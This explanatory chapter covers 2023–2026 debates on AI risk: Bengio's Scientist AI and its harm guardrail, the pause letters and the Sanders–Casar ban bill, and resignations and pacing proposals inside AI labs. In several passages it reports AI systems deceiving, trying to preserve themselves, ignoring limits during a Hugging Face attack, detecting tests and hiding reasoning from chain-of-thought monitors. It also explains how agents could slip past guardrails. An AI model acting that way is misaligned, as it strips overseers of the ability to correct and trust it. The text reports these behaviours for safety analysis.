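Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal, in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement he signed four months later. He said he launched LawZero in response to evidence that the most advanced models were deceiving, cheating and trying to preserve themselves.

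LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate what is true without having any goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which targets both sources of unintended goals that Bengio identified, imitation and reward.

To avoid imitation, the designers relabel the training text. An ordinary language model answers a question about a drug the way people do. Scientist AI would instead receive most text labeled as a claim that somebody made, with the source and date where known. A much smaller set of statements, such as proven theorems and direct measurements, would be labeled as facts. The system would learn to find the underlying facts that best explain both the claims and the labeled facts, and users could then ask about those underlying facts.

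The rule for weighing explanations is Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis *h* and data *D*,

*P*(*h* | *D*) = *P*(*D* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) / *P*(*D*)

Here *P*(*h*) is the probability before seeing the data and *P*(*h* | *D*) the probability afterwards. Suppose that 20% of drugs of some type work, and that companies announce success for 90% of those that work and 60% of those that don't. After an announcement, the probability that the drug works is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%, only slightly higher than the original 20%. If a later measurement result is sixteen times more likely when the drug works than when it doesn't, the probability rises to about 86%. A neural network can't do this calculation over every possible fact, so it would learn to approximate the result. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer would propose intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch,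 and the system would average over them.

The designers avoid reward by forbidding any training signal that depends on what happens after the system gives an answer. They judge it only on how well it explains a fixed body of past data. Earlier researchers had considered question-answering AIs but assumed they would have to reward them for future accuracy. Bengio points out that such a system could gain by lying. It might trick people into giving it more computing power, or prefer a world with fewer people because that would be easier to predict. A climate model has no preference about what people do with its forecast.

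The same predictor would also act as a safety check, or guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding program would ask it how likely some specified harm is if the answer goes out (*p*) and if it doesn't (*p*₀). It would withhold the answer when

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) > *α*

If releasing an answer raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left side would be about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block the answer and a threshold of 3 would allow it. Bengio thinks society should choose the threshold, *α*, depending on the harm.

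This check also helps with self-fulfilling predictions. If voters trusted an AI enough to follow its election forecast, it could name either candidate and be right. The program therefore checks what would happen if it published a particular answer.

### What LawZero has shown

The 2026 paper contains a theorem that holds under certain conditions. A predictor could cause serious harm through the guardrail only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took 50 particular mistakes, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of making all of them would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. Nothing in training rewards this pattern, so training should not make it much more likely than it would be by chance.

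The illustration's weak point is its assumption that the 50 mistakes are independent, because one false belief, such as that a certain pathogen is harmless, could produce them all. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a question about what their assumptions allow, and argue that dangerous patterns are rare among the networks that training starts from. Their guarantee also depends on the evidence, so a system that has correctly learned everything in its data can still miss a hazard the data doesn't reveal. The theorem doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes or people who misuse an honest system.

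The paper also specifies what the relabelling step has to achieve, but it doesn't give a finished method. The step is important because whoever decides which statements are facts and which are claims decides what the system takes for granted. The paper proposes labelling most ordinary sources as claims, which is the cautious choice.

In the spring of 2026 the practical tests were still plans. Bengio wanted to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, about the scale of GPT-J, and to retrain a strong existing model on the relabelled data. The retrained model would lack the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch, but it could show whether the method made a model more honest without making it less capable. He had raised about $35 million and was negotiating with governments for much more. Frontier-scale training would still need a company, a government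 or a much larger donor.

### Turning it into an agent

An honest predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user lists possible actions, asks the predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carries out the one most likely to succeed, and repeats. This loop pursues the goal even though the predictor has no goals of its own.

Bengio no longer treats this as an objection. Businesses want agents, so LawZero's next step is to build one from the predictor and have the guardrail check each action. But searching for the best action also tends to find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes a thousand harmful plans that would work has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

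He has two answers. The system would estimate how far to trust its own predictions and refuse when unsure. Developers would also train the part that chooses actions together with the part that checks them, inside one network, so that the first never learns to exploit the second. Joint training is more promising than adding a guardrail to somebody else's agent, which he admits could learn to get around it. But the published theorem covers only the predictor, and the paper states that its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agent. Anyone with a copy could also leave out the guardrail. Bengio concedes that a person who wanted AIs to replace humanity could do this, and concludes that technical safety is not enough without international agreements.

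Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, also reports criticism that the approach may not be so solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter. Bengio agreed that using Scientist AI as a separate monitor of equal ability would roughly double the computation a company uses for training, but a monitor that specialised in predicting harm could be smaller, so computation might not be the obstacle. Conjecture's cognitive emulation faced a different problem, since no rival was obliged to adopt it. Bengio expects that most companies would want a method that was both safe and competitive, and that governments would find it easier to regulate the rest once one existed.

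Bengio thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because it would have to reason in steps that it can check. That would make companies more likely to use it, but it would also make it more likely to speed up the race he wants to stop. Leahy warned in 2022 that safety research could have the same effect.

### A teacher and his former student

David Krueger, who trained under Bengio and two other supervisors between 2013 and 2021, now teaches at Bengio's university. Bengio thanked him for his help with both of his 2023 posts. Krueger's research is mostly about alignment and safety, so he is not a builder who changed position. He initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and in 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that wants to end "the reckless race to develop superintelligence" by informing and organising the public. It plans media appearances, training for advocates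 and partnerships with other groups. Krueger himself supports a moratorium.

Krueger argues in *AI is not inevitable*, a post announcing the group, that nobody can count on progress stalling before AI becomes dangerous, so uncertainty is the reason to stop. He thinks the barriers to stopping are "political, not technical". Bengio agrees about the uncertainty and also works on policy. He has proposed a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. But he spends most of his time on technical work, because he thinks governments and companies would behave differently if they had a safe alternative. If Krueger is right, they could stop without one. Bengio's design also still needs years of engineering, so the sooner dangerous systems arrive, the less it can help.

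Bengio's own forecasts have moved in that direction. In the spring of 2026, after about eight months of mathematical work on Scientist AI, he had grown more optimistic about alignment. He thought a small group was more likely to use AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship than people were to lose control of AI altogether. In a CBS News interview of 24 November 2026, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said he now expected things to go wrong sooner than he had before the attack on Hugging Face. LawZero had therefore turned to goals it could reach earlier.

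Bengio called it urgent to stop the advance toward more capable systems, and said that even safety researchers inside the companies were in some ways contributing to that advance. Asked whether he still felt positive about the future, he said, "For sure. I'm an optimist by nature." He gave no probability. His reason was that people can change course quickly when they see a danger, as they did in the pandemic.

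## What the statements and bills ask for, and which builders signed, 2023–2026

Between 2023 and 2025, Bengio signed three texts with very different demands: a request for a pause, a warning about extinction and a call to prohibit superintelligence. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the only one of the four texts that could become law.

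| | Open letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | None | Developing superintelligence | Ban: superintelligence and some "precursor" abilities. Pause: systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations |
| Duration | At least six months | None | Open-ended | Ban: permanent. Pause: temporary |
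| What would end it | No precise test | Nothing to end | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Ban: nothing. Pause: a fully staffed federal department with safety rules |
| Enforcement | A voluntary, verifiable pause, or else a government moratorium | None | None specified | Federal approval, forced dissolution of companies, up to 20 years in prison |
| Builders who signed or backed it | Bengio, Leahy, Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque, John Hopfield | Hinton, Bengio, Leahy, Mostaque, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Hinton, Bengio | Individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

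### A pause and a single sentence

The Future of Life Institute published the March 2023 letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Mostaque ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hopfield, a physicist, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Hinton for work on neural networks.

The signatories did not say how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If so, an outsider might have struggled to tell a six-month pause from an ordinary gap between large training runs.

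Other critics called the letter unenforceable. The signatories did want governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to a pause, but they gave governments no more precise a rule than they gave the laboratories. No pause followed, and a year later the institute observed that companies had instead invested heavily in training bigger models.

The Center for AI Safety published the 22-word extinction statement in May 2023 to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show worried experts how many others were worried too, not to set a rule. Five of OpenAI's leaders signed it: Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. So did Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic.

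The statement lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but governments still fund research on viruses and keep nuclear weapons despite fearing both. Someone could sign it sincerely and still go on to train a larger model. The signatures are good evidence that the people running the laboratories took the risk of extinction seriously, but very weak evidence that they wanted to stop development.

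### Two conditions and no judge

The signatories of the 2025 statement want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute announced the statement with hundreds of names. By late 2025 it had tens of thousands, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Members of the public could sign too, so the larger total is little evidence of how many builders agreed.

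Under the words "not lifted before", a government could keep the ban after scientists and the public were satisfied and still be doing what the signatories asked. Because the wording is "will be done", scientists would have to agree both that a safe method exists and that whoever builds superintelligence will use that method, which is partly a judgement about companies and governments.

The statement doesn't say which scientists count or how much agreement is enough. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them, so leaving out scientists who would be judging their employers' products would also leave out much of the expertise. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. A company could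 point out that most respondents gave a lower figure, but a signatory could answer that people wouldn't call an airliner safe just because most engineers put its chance of crashing below 10%.

In a poll of Americans that the institute published with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which seems to count everyone who didn't choose the status quo, including people with no opinion. The 64% also made their approval depend on scientists' agreement, so for them the statement's second condition, public support, might follow almost automatically from the first, scientific consensus. The poll doesn't show what people in other countries would accept.

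Prominent signatories interpreted the text in conflicting ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody can ever meet the first condition and the ban is permanent. Bengio, by contrast, described what people must do to advance safely toward superintelligence.

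This loose wording helped the institute bring together Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. Russell's remark is also the signatories' best reply to the charge of vagueness. He reads the statement as putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that superintelligence is safe without others first having to show that it is dangerous. That principle is coherent, and the authority Hinton wants, modelled on drug regulators, would rest on it too. But someone would still have to identify which projects aim to build superintelligence before asking for proof.

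On the statement's page, the institute defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but in the accompanying release it requires this only on "most" tasks. A system that beat everybody at 60% of tasks and failed at the rest would meet only the release's definition.

### What a working ban would need

Scher and colleagues, who work on governance at MIRI, describe how the prohibition could work in practice. They propose a treaty led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. The treaty would last until researchers had solved the critical alignment problems, which could take decades.

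Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They set the limits low because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with published parameters, took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, but training another model on that scale would be illegal.

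Inspectors would look for chips, because training runs of this size need thousands of them. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia training chip, outside a monitored building. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

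If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them running without a break would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations and about a week to reach 10²². So the cap on chips makes a secret run above the higher threshold very slow, but it does little to stop secret runs between the two thresholds. Those runs would become more worrying as better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation.

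For that reason the treaty would also require governments to ban algorithm research that advances toward superintelligence and work that makes the monitoring easier to evade. Scher and colleagues want these rules to be as narrow as possible, and compare them to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. They concede that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI, end the United States' lead, expose secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian rule. They think racing is worse, but say the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

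Someone can sign the 2025 statement without having any opinion on police searches for chips or on banning some mathematics. Bengio does have opinions on some of this. He wants controls built into chips and opposes a world government that watches everyone. But a signature alone doesn't show whether the signer would support the only detailed version of the ban or abandon the idea after seeing it.

### The bill

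Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and noted that he had not yet released the full text. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called the legislation "forthcoming". According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Sanders' office published the text on 23 September. Some outlets date the bill's introduction too early because it was announced before it was introduced.

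The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. A one-page summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had first defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covered any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

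A ban on AI that merely matches people would also have covered AGI. That could have mattered immediately, because OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

By 23 September the wording had become AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The new wording answers only part of the objection. A system exactly as good as a leading specialist in every field would be an AGI, because it matches people in each field. It would also exceed any individual across most fields, because no one is a leading lawyer, chemist and translator at once. Whether the bill bans such a system depends on whether "human performance" means one person's performance or that of the best person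 in each field.

The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the "precursor characteristics" the bill would prohibit, which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the AI's own functions. Scher and colleagues point out that models already lie to users despite their developers' efforts. A regulator who took "deceive" literally could ban products people use every day.

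Supporters could accept that the bill covers AGI and argue that it should. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AGI because they think an AGI able to do AI research might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Casar likewise wants to stop AI from replacing humans in developing new AI. If superintelligence could follow AGI that quickly, a law that waited for superintelligence would come too late. Opponents can fairly answer that voters who hear "superintelligence" may think the bill affects only a hypothetical machine.

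The separate pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the proposed treaty, so developers could keep training models of DeepSeek-R1's size. The Standard reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one they had not yet released. Taken literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault, even though the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

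The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had made its rules. A president who disliked the idea and left posts empty would prolong the pause, while one who supported it could end it sooner. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the bill's "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

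The bill would require American companies to stop at once but would only direct the United States to seek agreements with other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A national ban would still have some value because American companies are closest to the danger the bill describes, but by itself it would delay that danger only briefly.

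Few builders have publicly backed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two who have. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is weaker than endorsing the permanent prohibition in the bill. Their statements came two months after a July letter from laboratory employees. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same dangers, praised the lawmakers for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

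The bill has not become law, and in early November it was still in committee in both chambers. On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, though Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president has the power to do that. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January 2027 with a Senate majority behind him. That improves its chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law, because Trump has repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

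### Signing and continuing to build

Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Two of its co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Yuhuai Wu, signed the extinction statement. According to Scher and colleagues, Musk's explanation is that superintelligence would happen even without him.

Musk's position need not be hypocritical. A person can want everyone to stop and still prefer building to stopping alone. The letter called for a pause that would "include all key actors", so he broke no promise by building when the others carried on. But a new company also stood to gain if the leaders stopped at GPT-4, and nobody can tell from his signature alone how much each motive mattered.

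Mostaque signed both 2023 texts. The pause proposed in the letter would have affected Stability AI little, because it would have applied only to companies able to train a model stronger than GPT-4, and Stable Diffusion was far smaller than GPT-4. Leahy was in the same position at Conjecture.

Support for a compulsory limit would be better evidence of what Musk wants. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building AI data centres, and quoted Musk saying that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. WRE News' *Sanders and AOC Seek Moratorium on AI Data Center Construction* noted that he had not endorsed their bill. The lack of an endorsement doesn't prove much either, because he might want to slow AI down but reasonably think that stopping construction is a bad way to do it.

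To support the same bill's halt to construction, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the pause letter and the statement that Hinton and Bengio signed. This reads more into the signatures than they show, because a person can oppose superintelligence and still want plenty of data centres for medical research.

The companies have made conditional promises too. Sanders's office cites Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause scaling or delay releases if its models outgrew its safeguards, and similar language from OpenAI and Meta. Each company decides for itself whether its conditions have been met, while the 2025 statement doesn't specify who would decide. In September 2026 Sanders's office complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

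Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement in May 2023. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he said about three and a half years later, shortly before Sanders's speech, that Anthropic was stopping development of its most advanced models because people might lose control of them.

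## Researchers inside the laboratories, 2024–2026: resignations and calls to slow down

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that he was delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but he rejected stopping or pausing AI development. By then, people inside the leading laboratories had been warning the public for more than two years.

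The early warnings came mostly from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling superhuman AI with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, complained that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, six of them anonymously. The Hill reported that they complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked the companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, but didn't ask anyone to slow down.

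### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including some of the companies' leaders, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Willison later gave the total number of signatories as 1,324.

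The signatories worried that companies would automate AI research, which could start the recursive self-improvement that Hinton wants rules for. According to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, they saw a real risk that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work, which Fortune described as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. These might include a way for inspectors to check how much computation a rival is using. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so 6abc's headline overstates their request, which is closer to MIRI's "off switch" than to a pause.

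Signing the letter was not very risky. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the day after the letter was published, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of dissent, and better evidence that the companies were willing to let a government acquire the means to slow them down.

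The signatories said that no laboratory could afford to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a well-known puzzle in which two people each do better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off. Suppose that two companies can each slow down or race, and that these numbers stand for how much a company likes each outcome:

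| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when both could have had 3. Promising to slow down wouldn't help, because each company would gain by breaking the promise.

But a company that thinks winning the race might kill everyone should put a lower number than 4 in the bottom left, say 2. Slowing is then its best choice if the rival slows, though racing is still best if the rival races. If both companies think this way, neither wants to cheat as long as it is sure the other isn't cheating. So how hard it is to arrange a slowdown depends partly on whether the people running the laboratories believe what they say about the danger, and whether their rivals, including the Chinese ones, believe it too.

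### A chief scientist's warning

On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's internal results had given him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He traced his alarm to a night in mid-2023, when he and a colleague first saw results suggesting that they could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They stayed in the office, trying to accept that they would see machines smarter than themselves and wondering how to alert people.

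He thinks the methods for making models behave well are unreliable. In one method, another AI judges a model's actions against written principles and rewards those that comply. This works well in situations like those in training but can fail in others. He says the agents in the attack on Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits. Another method trains the model on text that encourages good behaviour. He says that enough later training on very hard tasks can teach such a model to twist its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

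OpenAI's main safeguard against these failures is to read what a reasoning model writes while it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the model for this writing, so training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that the safeguard is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to train, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing anything down. Leahy had expected models to do some of their thinking outside their parameters, and that part had seemed easier to oversee.

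Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which he wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce. But he also leads some of OpenAI's research on recursive self-improvement, and he says the company directs its research toward that goal because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He doubts that researchers should collectively accelerate this work greatly.

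He thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is defence. Somebody will build or steal dangerous AI, he argues, and people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to protect computer systems and stop rogue agents. Part of that defence needs no new models, since he also says there is a narrow window for using the best available ones to tighten the security of critical systems. The rest depends on the defenders' models behaving well, which he says nobody can yet guarantee as models get smarter.

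OpenAI had not fully automated its research by then. Fortune (2026) reported that agents were handling so much troubleshooting that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for it. But in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

Two days after Pachocki's post, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Coxon counts as a builder because pretraining researchers try to get as much ability as possible out of the chips and data they have. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) wrongly calls him a former safety researcher.

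Bilal Chughtai, who left Google DeepMind, really had done safety research there, so he is not a builder who changed position.

Coxon wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly." The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). He expected that superhuman systems could soon hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Leahy and Alfour had accused people in AI safety of something similar in 2023. Coxon was better placed to know what laboratory staff said to each other, although readers had only his word for it.

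Coxon had moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, translates his posts at length. In them, he says that many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in the risk to civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were racing anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

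Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But he feared that pressure to move fast would make teams skip steps later, and AI systems were already getting harder to monitor. He said models now detect when someone is testing them and take it into account. He also thought the industry could be too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that people used this to justify pressing on. Moving to a more careful company can't answer these objections, because they are about the race, which Anthropic is also in.

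Coxon said that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He was hopeful about pacing agreements between American laboratories, which he thought warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made more feasible. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and said that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* describes this as a ban on only certain advances. A ban on all improvements would amount to a pause, but Coxon said only that it might be needed.

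Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares. Staff must work there for six months before they own any, and he left two months short of that, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed. He still had shares in OpenAI from his earlier job, and they later caused him some embarrassment.

### The colleague who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the chance that AI kills everyone, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Newport, who quotes the post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found responses like this more shocking than the resignation.

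Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10% in one decade, a higher rate than Hinton's 10% to 20% over the next few decades. If Hinton means three decades with the risk spread evenly, his estimate is about 3% to 7% per decade.

Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI more capable than people would obey them. Coxon could hardly have made a stronger case against the company, but Hubinger kept working there.

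Coxon and Hubinger were deciding whether to stay in different kinds of jobs. If Coxon stayed, he would be making models more capable, which was what he feared. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose someone working on control and would not necessarily slow down. Two people who saw the same level of danger could therefore reasonably choose differently. But the two kinds of work aren't fully separate, because, as Pachocki says, the concrete progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI.

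### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

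Amodei explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little about such dangers from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he thought that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. EleutherAI had earlier argued that people need large models to study the danger. Amodei uses this argument to support a slowdown and to defend not having had one earlier. Its weakness is that a company can always expect its next model to be more instructive.

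Amodei was asking for less than a pause. Pacing, he wrote, does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
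- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. They would let each company see whether its rivals were racing, in the terms of the table above. Amodei said the second step is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to limit their output can break competition law.

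The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman agreed, and that Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. That makes his third step harder, since it asks China to cooperate while he tries to hold the country back. Among the first responses, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

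### A stock market debut and a six-week delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and by the end of the day investors valued the company at about $1.27 trillion. Coxon spent part of the day outside its San Francisco head office, talking to protesters who wanted a ban on AI that builds AI. According to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), he said Anthropic must refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, which he accused it of planning for 2027. He thought the process could compress decades of research into months and produce very dangerous systems by the end of that year.

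This went further than his September demands because he now wanted a company to give up one kind of work altogether, though he still wasn't calling for a stop to all frontier development. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had no choice but to coordinate and slow down, and he told ordinary users to keep using chatbots, which he considers useful. He would have liked to do safety research but thought there wasn't enough time. He now sees the problem as political rather than technical and thinks only political action will slow the companies.

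Ten days earlier, at Stanford University, he had called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but hesitated to part with them because he liked money. After people mocked him for it online, he promised to give everything he makes from the shares to AI safety organisations, though he hasn't said which.

METR, which Anthropic had invited to review its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

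On 30 November, Amodei announced that he had delayed the start of pretraining for the next model by six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that measure, Anthropic was giving up between a ninth and a quarter of the American lead. But if progress were twice as fast as before, a year with a complete six-week stoppage would still produce about 77% more progress than an uninterrupted year at the old pace. The shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not seem troubled.

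### Leave and warn, or stay and build

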